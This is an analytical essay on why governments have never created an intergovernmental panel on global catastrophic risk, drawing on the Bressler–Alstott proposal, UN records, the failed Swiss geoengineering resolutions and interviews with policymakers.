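# Why no intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risk has been created

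## What a panel on global catastrophic risk would be and who has asked for one

An intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risk would be a standing scientific body, answerable to governments, that assesses every hazard that could kill a large part of humanity or bring down civilisation. The hazards usually listed are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Governments have since set up panels on biodiversity and on chemicals, and in 2025 the United Nations added one on AI. Each covers a single subject. No general panel exists, and none of the published proposals for one names a government willing to ask for it.

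### Which risks it would cover

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of global catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, describes a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, perhaps as much as a quarter, or drastically changes the course of human society. Humanity could recover from such an event, but not from an existential catastrophe, in which it dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Existential risk is the extreme part of global catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017), a report by Oxford researchers with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, also counts a catastrophe as existential if people survive but cannot rebuild.

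Whether a panel covered existential risk or global catastrophic risk would determine what it worked on. The same Oxford report cites models in which a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, an estimate that may be pessimistic. A war of that size probably would not end humanity, so a panel with a strictly existential mandate could leave it aside, but a panel on global catastrophic risk could hardly do so.

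The fullest design for a panel uses one of the narrower definitions of global catastrophic risk. Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, count only risks that could cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. They exclude the Black Death because civilisation did not collapse globally, although by their figures it killed about 13% of the people then alive, which is above the ten-per-cent threshold. The United States used a broader definition in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which, as Sundaram and Mani quote it, extends to "significant harm to human civilization".

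There is also a dispute about values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term existential risk, defined it partly by the loss of humanity's potential, and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines it wholly that way. *Democratising Risk* argues that measuring catastrophe by lost value assumes utilitarian and longtermist ethics (longtermism gives great weight to people who will live in the far future), which most people do not hold. If that is right, 193 governments would find it easier to sign a mandate that refers to deaths and collapse than one that refers to potential.

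### Panels, agencies and commissions

The members of an intergovernmental panel are states. Scientists write the assessments, but governments approve the work plan and, in the IPCC's case, the summary for policymakers line by line. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit this procedure with winning the support of all 195 participating governments, but say it also slows the work and leads to political bargaining over scientific summaries.

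An independent expert panel, such as the new AI panel, is made up of scientists who serve in a personal capacity and publish without government approval of the wording. Some bodies fall between this model and an intergovernmental panel. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), for instance, has 31 member states, each of which nominates independent experts.

A UN agency or office differs from a panel in having a permanent staff that runs programmes and coordinates other people's work. The World Health Organization, for example, publishes assessments but also manages health emergencies. A commission takes one question, reports and dissolves, so unlike a standing panel it has no further cycle in which to win over governments that reject its findings. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development, which ran from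 2005 to 2008 with more than 400 experts, had this problem. Its reports favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result.

Most of the people who have asked the UN for something on existential risk have asked for an office rather than a panel.

### How the UN system gets a panel, and who pays

The most formal way to create a panel is a resolution of the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. The Assembly created UNSCEAR this way in 1955, and UNSCEAR still reports directly to it. Velasco and colleagues say this route offers a universal mandate, permanence and, often, a place in the UN's core budget, but the Assembly can take years to address a new issue.

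UN agencies can also create a panel by their own decision. The IPCC began this way, with two UN bodies, and the General Assembly endorsed it. Several agencies jointly run GESAMP, a group of 15 to 20 experts on marine pollution. It can meet quickly on a new threat such as ocean plastics, but its advice has to pass through each agency before it reaches governments. Governments can instead make a separate agreement among themselves, as they did in 2012 for the biodiversity platform, IPBES, which the General Assembly later recognised. Some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, have their own scientific panels.

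The two main sources of money are the UN's regular budget, which comes from dues assessed on every member, and voluntary contributions from donors. UNSCEAR is funded from the regular budget, which keeps it stable and small. The IPCC combines support from UN agencies with voluntary contributions, so it can do more but depends on its donors. IPBES has a trust fund and must raise money constantly, which Velasco and colleagues warn may influence what it studies. A body that the Assembly creates has a much better claim on the regular budget than one that a group of governments sets up outside the Assembly.

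### The Bressler and Alstott proposal

R. Daniel Bressler, a climate economist, and Jeff Alstott, who works on technology policy, published their design on 18 September 2023 in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risk. A draft probably existed six years earlier, because the notes list 2016 and 2017 as the dates when they consulted some of their sources.

Bressler and Alstott note that research on catastrophes is spread over physics, biology, economics, psychology and a dozen other fields, while the international bodies that summarise research each cover a single domain. The panel they propose would review published research, without doing any of its own, to assess whether each hazard could end civilisation, and it would compare hazards on the same basis. On climate change, for instance, it would leave the general picture to the IPCC and examine how warming could itself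 become a global catastrophe and how it would change the likelihood and size of others.

The panel's members would be states, although the published title says "international". The panel would be a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, with a Delegates Assembly in which each participating country has one delegate, who serves as both a political and a technical representative. The delegates would elect a chair and three vice-chairs and decide which working groups to have. They would meet in full every five years and more briefly every year, and could vote remotely between meetings. The proposal describes two working groups as an illustration. One would cover specific risks, with task forces on nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other would cover questions that apply across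 risks: how to forecast rare events, how failures spread through connected systems, how people misjudge such risks, what a catastrophe costs, and how to scan for dangers nobody has yet identified.

A report would go through these steps:

1. The board of a working group proposes a topic. Delegates have one month to vote, and 90% must agree.
2. The board picks two team leads, one from a developed and one from a developing economy. For a report on a specific risk, one must come from the natural or technical sciences and the other from the social sciences. They recruit volunteer authors, who draft the findings in about a year.
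3. Outside experts criticise the draft anonymously, and an independent monitor settles disputes between them and the authors.
4. The authors revise and add a technical summary and a summary for policymakers with recommendations. Delegates have two months to comment, and they vote yes or no on each recommendation, so that the authors learn that, say, 68% of countries support the third one.
5. Delegates endorse the final text. They vote on the findings as a whole, on the technical summary section by section and on the policymakers' summary line by line, and each item needs 90%.

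At the end of each five-year cycle, the working groups would condense their reports into summaries of their own, which delegates would approve by the same rule. The authors expect these summaries to be the most widely read documents.

The design differs from the IPCC in two ways. The reports would not have to seek consensus, and would state where experts agree, where they disagree and how uncertain each finding is. They would also give room to "long tail" possibilities outside the range most experts expect. This suits the subject, since experts are far apart on several of these risks and the unlikely cases are the reason for the panel. The scientists would have this freedom in drafting, but a line about an outlying possibility would still need the approval of nine delegates in ten, so about twenty countries could strike it out. In later discussion of the idea, Bressler himself guessed that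 the panel's findings might be more conservative than those of a single country's assessment. He thought this had some use, as a sign of which policies governments could accept.

The other feature of Bressler and Alstott's proposed panel is that it would recommend policies, contrary to the usual advice on such bodies. Velasco and colleagues, who reviewed seven decades of panels, think panels should inform policy without prescribing it, and they attribute UNSCEAR's reputation to its refusal to set standards. Advising nuclear powers on their arsenals would quickly test which view is right.

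The proposal compares the panel's cost with that of the IPCC, which ran on roughly $4.5 million a year at the time. Writers and reviewers would work unpaid, and the developed countries on each working group's board would pay for its staff of five to ten. The panel would have the Assembly's mandate, but part of its money would come from a handful of rich states.

The proposal's short passage on adoption concludes that a resolution "seems achievable" because the benefits are global, the budget is small, and the Assembly passes most of its resolutions without a vote, as it did when it endorsed the IPCC. That is a reasonable judgement about the vote, but the passage leaves out everything before it, in particular the need for a sponsor, a state that drafts the resolution, gathers support for it and carries it through negotiation. The plan for implementation begins with the words "once adopted".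 When a doctoral researcher later asked how to get involved, Bressler answered that this was only a proposal and that he knew of nobody working to implement it.

### What reached governments

The request that got furthest was for a UN office, not an intergovernmental panel. In April 2021 the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, published a memo, *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021), on the need for a central UN office to identify and monitor long-term threats to human survival. In June its open letter, *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021), asked Secretary-General António Guterres to facilitate a General Assembly resolution mandating a feasibility study of such an office. Even if the request had fully succeeded, it would have produced only that study. The office itself would have coordinated research and strategic thinking,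 with no panel of states to approve its findings. The Millennium Project (2021) announced that September that the signatories included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, and Oscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and Nobel peace laureate.

In its memo, The Millennium Project says that governments must endorse the idea for it to get onto the Assembly's agenda, and invites the national missions in New York to offer a resolution. According to The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022), Guterres received the letter on 2 September 2021 and asked the network's head, Jerome Glenn, to meet the official in charge of strategic planning in the Secretary-General's office. Eight days after receiving the letter, Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for reforming the UN. finm and ab (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential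 risk and future generations (summary)*, noted with some surprise that the report discussed existential risk by name and suggested institutions to manage it. The report's proposals included a periodic Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report.

Glenn told his signatories in March 2022 that the UN's own programme now included the main idea of the office they had called for. Their letter had been public since the previous June, but it was delivered only eight days before the programme came out, too late for the delivery to have had much influence. Glenn no longer asked governments for the feasibility study. He now wanted signatories to ask their foreign ministers to endorse Guterres's report in the General Assembly, which was then holding consultations on it. The network later surveyed 189 futurists and other experts on the programme's proposals, including a summit, a futures laboratory and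 the risk reports, according to Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future*.

For a 2017 study funded by a Finnish ministry, the Global Priorities Project held workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, collected 107 ideas, and narrowed them to 17, then six, then three recommendations. One was to build international attention to existential risk through a General Assembly statement, a UN office that might start as a team inside an existing body, or a High-Level Panel, which is a commission that the Secretary-General appoints. The project dropped the idea of a UN forecasting body, and its published tables do not include a scientific panel of states. Unlike Bressler and Alstott, it recognized that an office would need steady finance, a promise not to draw on other institutions' resources and, quite possibly, a member state to champion it. There is no sign that Finland took on that role.

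Ord is sometimes mentioned in connection with calls for a panel. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a commentary in The Alternative Global that disagrees with him, presents him as arguing for strong global institutions in general, which is less specific than a design for a panel.

Governments had hardly discussed such risks as a category. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library and found 97 mentions of existential risks, 67 of them about nuclear war, and few references to existential risks as a group. UN officials have since shown more interest. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) is a briefing note on global and existential catastrophes written for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council.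 Two research institutes, in Cambridge and Geneva, also started a network of academics and policy experts that they called a science-policy interface on global catastrophic risk. Neither the note nor the network needed a decision by states.

No draft resolution for a general panel has turned up, and neither has a formal government submission of the idea or a resolution on the feasibility study that the Millennium Project wanted. This is based mostly on what proponents have published, and they had good reason to announce any sponsor they found. A paper that a mission circulated privately would not appear in those publications, and a thorough search of the UN's own documents could still turn up a resolution or submission. As late as December 2025, when Velasco and colleagues listed the subjects on which the UN might consider a new panel, they named only single subjects: quantum technologies,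 outer space, synthetic biology, neurotechnology and geoengineering.

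## How to explain an institution that was never created

Researchers can study why the IPCC exists by tracing the actions of the officials and scientists who founded it. A panel on global catastrophic risk has no founders, and because no state appears to have submitted a draft resolution to create one, it has no recorded opponents either. It is therefore easy to propose almost any explanation for its absence and hard to show that a given one is wrong.

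### Refused, diluted or never requested

Governments may lack a panel because they refused a request for one, because they bargained the request down until little remained, or because no state ever asked for one. If they refused, an explanation has to identify who objected and what they wanted to protect. Meeting records and closing statements usually help.

An explanation of dilution has to cover both sides, because supporters of the original idea also accepted the weak version. In forest policy, for example, a group of industrialised countries pressed for a binding convention around 1990, but after eight rounds of talks governments settled for the UN Forum on Forests, which they explicitly denied any power to make policy. As Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues recount in *International Nonregimes* (2007), the United States and Brazil wanted a weak forum because it could not interfere with their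 own forest policies. Canada, France, Norway and Russia still wanted a treaty, and they helped weaken the forum so that its failure would show that a treaty was needed.

If no state asked for a panel, then no state objected to one, and the question is why none asked. Perhaps none saw a need for a panel, or perhaps some did but expected to lose. Dimitrov and colleagues allow for both possibilities, which are difficult to tell apart from outside because neither leaves a record.

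Published documents contain no request for a general panel. The Millennium Project's request for a UN office is harder to classify, because its influence on the Secretary-General's programme is doubtful. The lack of any request for a panel limits what interviews can show. An official who explains today why her government would oppose a general panel is predicting how it would have voted, and she may be wrong.

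### Causes of something that did not happen

A condition is necessary for the panel if there could be no panel without it. A sponsor is necessary for any panel that the General Assembly creates, because some state has to table the resolution. A condition is sufficient if it is enough by itself. No single condition is sufficient to create the panel, but several are sufficient to prevent it. Suppose that creating the panel (P) requires a sponsor (S), a mandate that enough states accept (M) and funding (F). With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

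P → (S ∧ M ∧ F), and therefore (¬S ∨ ¬M ∨ ¬F) → ¬P

The panel needs all three, so the lack of any one of them prevents it, and all three may be lacking at once.

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when several obstacles could each have prevented the panel. If a proposed panel has neither a sponsor nor money, supplying only one would not create it, so the test would count neither lack as a cause. A better test is whether an obstacle would have prevented the panel on its own.

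If, for illustration, each of the three conditions had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, the panel would have a one-in-eight chance of being created. Advocates who guaranteed a sponsor would raise that to one in four, so the panel would still probably not be created. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a determined sponsor also looks for donors and bargains over the mandate, so a sponsor would probably help more than this calculation suggests.

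Causes also differ in how close they are to the outcome. The immediate cause of the panel's absence is that no state tabled a resolution to create it. The underlying causes are whatever kept states from doing so, perhaps doubt about the risks, a belief that other bodies already do the work, or fear of the cost. If a foreign ministry dropped the idea because it would duplicate existing work, that helps explain why no state tabled a resolution and is not a rival explanation. The same underlying causes could also defeat a resolution after a state tabled it.

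An explanation also needs dates, because the absence has lasted for decades and its causes may have changed. The turn towards an AI panel since 2023 might explain why nobody has asked for a general panel lately, but it cannot explain why nobody asked in 2017.

A claim that a panel would have been created if events had gone differently is safest when it changes little. Dimitrov and colleagues recommend altering as few well-established facts as possible, a rule taken from work on counterfactual history. Supposing that Finland, which had paid for a report on existential risk, then submitted a resolution changes one decision by one ministry. It is much harder to say what would have followed if the nuclear powers had welcomed a panel that compared their arsenals with pandemics, because that changes far more.

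### What research on absent institutions predicts

Political scientists use the word "regime" for the agreed rules and institutions through which states manage an issue. Dimitrov and colleagues coined the term "nonregime" for an issue without one, and sorted nonregimes by how far the effort to create a regime had got. In Type A there has been no serious effort, and a mere suggestion by one party that a regime would be desirable does not count. In Type B negotiations have started and stalled, as they did on forests. In Type C states tried, failed and gave up. The general panel is Type A because it has been proposed in a conference paper but never negotiated.

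Their working definition covers only missing treaties, and a panel is not a treaty, but their broader definition leaves room for missing intergovernmental organisations. They call an absence puzzling only if states would gain jointly from cooperation and at least one other factor favours it, such as a public discourse that presents a regime as desirable or a dominant power that wants one. The absence of a general panel probably meets these conditions, since a shared assessment would serve every government and a small literature argues for one. It may not meet a stricter condition in the working definition, that at least three countries already have national policy on the subject. Many countries have policies on pandemics or nuclear weapons, but it is doubtful that two besides the United States, with its 2022 Act, treat catastrophic risk as a subject of its own. If they do not, there was little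 reason to expect an international body.

Coral reefs are the closest parallel among the paper's six cases, and they suggest that publicity is not enough to create an institution. Environmental groups had campaigned for reefs, the United States, Japan, France and Australia supported action, and no industry opposed it, but governments never negotiated a treaty. About eighty of them joined an informal network, the International Coral Reef Initiative. Its members preferred to keep it informal, partly because they thought it would have more influence if other institutions did not see it as a competing agency. The paper attributes the lack of a treaty largely to gaps in the science. Researchers could document the decline of reefs but not the harm it did across borders, so governments had no clear reason to bind one another.

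For a general panel, this predicts that governments will be slowest to act on the hazards they know least about. The comparison is imperfect, because a panel's purpose is to reduce that ignorance, and because a global catastrophe by definition causes harm across borders. Governments are instead unsure how likely such a catastrophe is. The coral case also predicts that states will be content with a loose network where one exists, and the network of academics and policy experts on catastrophic risk might serve that purpose. The two arms-control cases, on small arms and short-range nuclear weapons, point to a different obstacle: the states whose agreement matters most have the most to lose. A general panel that assessed nuclear war would presumably face the same obstacle. The paper calls its reading of all six cases tentative, and it found no factor that explained every one.

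Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, studied an earlier stage, when campaigners have to persuade other campaigners. Advocates of a new cause rarely reach governments directly. They pitch it to "hubs", the large organisations at the centre of an advocacy network. Her book argues that causes need these hubs to succeed, according to a summary on the Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics. Carpenter calls the hubs' screening of causes "agenda vetting". Autonomous weapons are one of her examples. Human Rights Watch gave them little attention for years despite lobbying, she writes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, but other organisations joined readily once it took the lead.

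For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues held focus groups with people who work in human security, the field concerned with the safety of people rather than states. Participants named five sets of factors that affect which issues are taken up: the qualities of the person promoting an issue, those of the organisation that might adopt it, the wider politics, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When they judged particular issues, they relied most consistently on the last two. An account of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that practitioners' answers changed with the question, which matters for any study that uses interviews. They stressed what donors, governments and the media cared about when asked in general how they chose issues, but when asked about a specific neglected issue, they said that it was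 too controversial, too hard to measure, or too much in conflict with concerns the network already championed.

A general panel would face all three objections, and an organisation working on climate or disarmament might see it as a competitor for attention. Agenda vetting therefore predicts that single-hazard panels will have a large organisation's support and that the general panel will not. It also predicts that support would grow quickly if one such organisation adopted the idea. The theory assumes, though, that somebody pitches the idea to these organisations. If nobody took Bressler and Alstott's proposal to them, they had no chance to reject it.

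### Solar geoengineering: a panel requested twice

There is no record of negotiations over a general panel on global catastrophic risk, but there is a good one for a panel on solar geoengineering, which was also never created. Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member and governs the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), to set up expert work on it.

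Switzerland made its first attempt at the session of 11–15 March 2019. Nine other countries backed the draft according to Chemnick (2019), and a dozen according to the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*. The draft asked for an assessment of geoengineering technologies, both solar methods and carbon dioxide removal, and of ways to govern each. An independent expert group was to advise on the assessment, which was due by August 2020 (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2019).

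The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. Two observers who attended recall in Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on geoengineering* (2024) that the opponents wanted the IPCC to do the assessment instead of UNEP, and wanted carbon removal and solar methods handled separately. The United States also resisted language on precaution and on forms of knowledge other than scientific analysis. The sponsors cut their request until, as Chemnick reported, they were asking UNEP only to compile current research and a list of UN bodies that had passed resolutions on the subject. That also failed, and Switzerland withdrew the draft late on 13 March.

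Legal Planet's *Governing Geoengineering at the United Nations?* (2019) calls the outcome unsurprising because leaders mostly had no political incentive to act. That fairly describes most of the governments present, but not the United States and Saudi Arabia, which cared enough to oppose even a compilation.

Switzerland and Monaco tabled a new draft in December 2023 for the session of 26 February to 1 March 2024. It covered only solar methods, which met one of the objections from 2019, and proposed a scientific expert group, with UNEP as its secretariat, and a report on the state of the science, who was doing what, the risks and benefits, and the ethics. Senegal and Guinea were early supporters but withdrew during the preparatory talks (Chatterjee 2024, *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation). That left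 Georgia and Israel as co-sponsors.

Two groups of states then objected for opposite reasons. Djibouti, speaking for the African countries, called the technology a severe and perhaps existential risk. They wanted the text to cite their environment ministers' call for a global mechanism for "non-use". They also wanted any assessment to cover only risks, and preferred a repository of information to an expert report. The United States, with Saudi Arabia and usually Japan, wanted the assessment to include potential benefits and leave out ethics and regulation. The European Union took a position between them, favouring precaution and a broad assessment. Indonesia, Russia and Cuba said they would prefer an intergovernmental platform to a group of experts.

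Countries also disagreed about which institution should do the work. The African countries wanted UNEP to lead. The United States, Saudi Arabia and China said this would duplicate work already under way at the World Meteorological Organization and the IPCC, and the United States named the World Climate Research Programme as the right body. Other delegations saw that programme as a narrow network of climate scientists. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, add that a leading researcher on solar geoengineering co-chaired the programme's project on the subject, which alarmed some of these delegations. Biermann and Gupta favour non-use of the technology, but their account of the dispute agrees with Chatterjee's.

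The last compromise text would only have explored the need for a repository, and it also lacked enough support. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 29 February, according to Malay Mail (2024). Switzerland said in its closing statement that delegates generally agreed on the need for more research and better access to information. They could not agree on who should gather the information or whether it should cover benefits.

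The failure was specific to the subject. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19 February* (2024) records 15 resolutions adopted at the same session, out of 19 drafts. The Assembly had adopted 23 in 2019. Switzerland was a committed sponsor with years of experience, and its request was small, so a sponsor may be necessary but is clearly not sufficient. The refusal in 2024 also had more than one sufficient cause. The Assembly works by consensus, so either the African countries or the United States and its allies could have stopped the expert group even if the other side had been satisfied.

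It is uncertain how much of this applies to a general panel. The fear that research on solar geoengineering would give polluters an excuse has no counterpart for asteroids or supervolcanoes, but the arguments over duplication, scope and the choice of institution could arise over almost any hazard. The venue also matters, because the General Assembly can vote when consensus fails. Biermann and Gupta suggest that opponents of solar geoengineering might go there next, since countries of the global South have a majority.

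### What each explanation predicts

People who ask why there is no general panel often look for what existing panels had in common. Dimitrov and colleagues object that most research on regimes has done the same and so has no control group. For example, committed networks of experts appear in accounts of the founding of many environmental treaties, but there was also such a network for coral reefs and no treaty followed. Someone who studied only the successes would have concluded that such networks were the deciding factor.

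A sounder method is to find what very different successes share and check whether that factor is missing in failures that otherwise resemble them. The Environment Assembly is a good place to make the second comparison. In 2022, between the two failed Swiss attempts, it agreed to set up a panel on chemicals and waste. The venue, the rules and most of the delegations were the same, but the subject was different.

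The recent panels, with their founding dates, are:

- Effects of nuclear war: December 2024
- Chemicals, waste and pollution: 2025
- Artificial intelligence: 2025
- Antimicrobial resistance (infections that drugs no longer cure): none by December 2025, when Velasco and colleagues described negotiations as still under way

A comparison with the panels that were created should also include the failures, among them the single subjects, from quantum technology to geoengineering, that Velasco and colleagues list as candidates for a panel. None of these subjects had a panel at the end of 2025. Having a single subject is therefore not enough to get a panel, and breadth cannot be the only obstacle to a general one.

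The five common explanations for the missing general panel make different predictions about this record.

| Explanation | Which panels states found | When they found them | What officials would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about speculative risks | Panels on hazards with measured harm, such as radiation or pollution | After a disaster or a body of data has made the harm plain | The risk is remote, or nobody can estimate it |
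| Overlap with existing bodies | Panels on subjects that no agency covers | After a review has identified a gap | Another body already does this |
| No sponsoring state | Panels on any subject that some state gains from leading | Soon after a sponsor comes forward | Interesting, but not our priority; or they have never heard of the idea |
| Budget cuts and reform fatigue | Few of any kind, and mostly cheap or donor-funded ones | Fewer as UN money runs short | No new bodies, or only within existing resources |
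| Displacement by the AI panel | An AI panel and nothing broader | Interest in a general panel falls after 2023, having existed before | AI is more urgent, or the AI panel should come first |

States short of money founded three panels in little more than a year, which counts against the simplest version of the budget explanation, that such states create no panels at all. It does not rule out a version in which the same states balk at a large or open-ended mandate.

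Officials' statements are the weakest of these tests, because a government can give one reason and act on another. The overlap explanation predicts that governments will object to duplication, and three governments used that argument against the Swiss draft in 2024. One check is whether the objector would accept the same work in the institution it names. The United States partly passes this check. It supported the World Climate Research Programme's project, and later in the talks it said that UNEP could work with that programme. But in 2019 the opponents had named the IPCC as the right place. The research programme was also the option least likely to take up ethics and regulation, which the United States wanted left out. The United States probably objected to a broad mandate at least as much as to duplication.

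## Whether officials doubt the risks

The simplest explanation for the missing panel is that officials do not take its subject seriously enough to want one. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Officials regard global catastrophic risks as speculative.
2. A scientific panel needs an accepted body of evidence to assess.
3. Governments do not create panels that would have nothing to assess.
4. Governments have therefore not created a general panel.

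Few would dispute that governments avoid panels with nothing to do, so the argument depends on what officials believe and how much agreed evidence a panel needs.

The word "speculative" covers three doubts. An official may doubt that the risks are real, perhaps because she thinks people will always be able to switch an AI system off. She may accept that they are real but doubt that anyone can measure them. Or she may accept both and still doubt that "global catastrophic risk" is a useful category, since volcanologists and arms-control experts have little to learn from each other. Only the doubt about measurement directly implies that a panel would have nothing to assess. An official who thinks the risks are imaginary might welcome a panel that could confirm it, and one who objects to the category would still see plenty for scientists to assess but would divide the work among several bodies.

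Few officials can think that every hazard on the usual list is imaginary, since nuclear weapons exist and every health ministry had to deal with COVID-19. But they could still doubt the risks that a panel would study. On climate change, Bressler and Alstott's proposed panel would concentrate on the most extreme outcomes and leave the rest to the IPCC. If it divided every subject that way, it would study the least observed part of each, and an official who accepted all of mainstream climate science and epidemiology could still think its work was guesswork.

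### Interviews with policymakers

The most direct evidence of what officials think comes from *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), which draws on interviews with 16 people between late 2019 and the end of 2020. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others worked for companies or civil society groups. All dealt with policy on AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophic threats. The researchers started with contacts they trusted and then interviewed people those contacts introduced, which gave them access to some very senior policymakers.

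Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes and used open questions about the person's work, the dangers technology might bring over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance would cope, what stood in the way of improving it, and what part democratic processes should play. Nathan and Hyams started without a hypothesis to test. They used reflexive thematic analysis, in which they labelled passages of the transcripts with short codes and combined the codes into themes, revising the codes as they went. This method is good at finding the range of attitudes in a group, but it cannot measure how common each one is.

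The researchers identified four themes, which they called scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government. Scepticism here meant doubt that existing governance would work in a catastrophe, not doubt that a catastrophe could happen. Most of those quoted on the point were plainly worried. A UN policy lead on health security, speaking about pandemics in early 2020, said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An AI policy author did not know what the response to a large international AI crisis would be. In late 2019 a senior government adviser observed that the United States had changed its thinking about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemic preparedness the same way.

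That last remark fits one prediction of the doubt explanation, that states act on a hazard after a disaster has made the harm clear. But the adviser did not suggest that governments thought pandemics were imaginary. The interviewees mostly attributed inaction to incentives and time, and Nathan and Hyams grouped these reasons under realism. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies find it very hard to get steady funding, partly because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable. According to an intergovernmental civil servant, staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little reason to look at risk because they respond to mandates from member states, the daily news and competition from other UN agencies. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

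Nathan and Hyams also sorted the obstacles by level. They listed short-term incentives, the topic's marginal place, policy language and the inertia of existing policy as institutional obstacles, and economic and strategic competition as societal ones. Their interviewees identified no new obstacle at the individual level, which would include personal disbelief. This is only weak evidence against disbelief, because people rarely name their own closed minds as the problem. Nathan and Hyams nevertheless cite climate policy as a precedent, since senior decision-makers there have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it.

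In other parts of the interviews, two people commented on how officials might react to global catastrophic risk as a category. One thought that talk of it "scares" senior leaders and that people who work on risk mitigation would find it "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to the language policymakers already use. The other, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to mention global catastrophic and existential risk to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Both were predicting how somebody else would react, so their remarks are second-hand evidence about senior officials. Neither said that leaders think the risks are unreal, and it would be odd for leaders to fear something they considered imaginary.

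Other interviewees distrusted grand designs. Nathan and Hyams call this attitude the "Burkean mood", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of attempts to rebuild institutions from abstract principles. The UN health security lead said that turf battles and mission creep would defeat new systems, however well designed. A leading AI policymaker found it difficult to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. These two comments are the most relevant in the interviews to a general panel, and they are objections to its newness and its breadth. Nathan and Hyams add that interviewees did not bring up new institutions, such as commissions for future generations, unprompted. They placed more hope in scientists, funders and professional standards.

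An account from Congress also suggests that those at the top may not need to believe in the risks for action to follow. An interviewee who works to influence legislators persuaded a senior aide that some aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. Together they made a small change to the wording of a directive, which would direct a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither cared about these issues nor understood them.

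Nathan and Hyams say that their 16 interviews cannot support general claims about policymakers. The interviewees came through trusted contacts and spent an hour on the subject, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues. The only national institutions in the description of the sample are British and American, and the study left out officials who work on nuclear weapons, climate or volcanoes. The main questions did not mention an international scientific panel, and it remains unknown what a diplomat from Brazil or Indonesia would think of one.

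### Few mentions in UN documents

UN documents cover far more governments than these interviews. Boyd and Wilson counted 97 mentions of existential risk in the UN's digital library, more than two-thirds of which concerned nuclear war, and they infer "inadequate attention" from this count. They want member states to press for UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, comparable to its existing work on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

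A count of mentions can show, at most, that officials pay little attention to a risk. They may not mention it because they don't believe in it or because they have never thought about it. If one delegation had raised a hazard and others had called it fanciful, the documents would show disbelief, but the count does not separate dismissive mentions from worried ones.

The small number could also have more ordinary causes. A paper on pandemic influenza may describe a disaster that kills tens of millions of people without presenting it as a risk to human existence. Subjects also tend to enter UN documents because a state has put them on an agenda. Nuclear weapons were on the General Assembly's agenda from its first resolution, in January 1946, which dealt with atomic energy, but no delegation has had a comparable reason to bring up supervolcanoes.

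No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet Boyd and Wilson's comparison with near-Earth objects implies that the UN already does something about asteroids. A remote hazard can therefore still get onto the UN's agenda.

Research on how people judge rare disasters suggests why they might neglect a danger they do not deny. Nathan and Hyams cite the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (*The tragedy of the uncommons*, 2016) among those who argue that biases lead people to misjudge risks of low probability and high impact. One such bias is to estimate how likely something is by counting how often it has happened. This works well for floods and car accidents but not for human extinction, because people can never have a past case to count.

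Schubert, Caviola and Faber found in *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) that people do not regard the end of humanity as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. An earlier study by Bruce Tonn found that people do not expect humanity to end within the next 500 years. Both studies concern the general public, and officials may think differently. If they do not, a mandate confined to extinction would have little appeal for them. This would be much less of a problem for a panel on global catastrophic risk, which would also deal with catastrophes that most people survive.

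These psychological biases may explain why states are slow to act on any hazard that nobody remembers. But people in every government have them, and governments have still founded panels on some rare dangers. Psychology alone therefore cannot explain why states acted on nuclear war in 2024 but have never acted on catastrophic risk in general.

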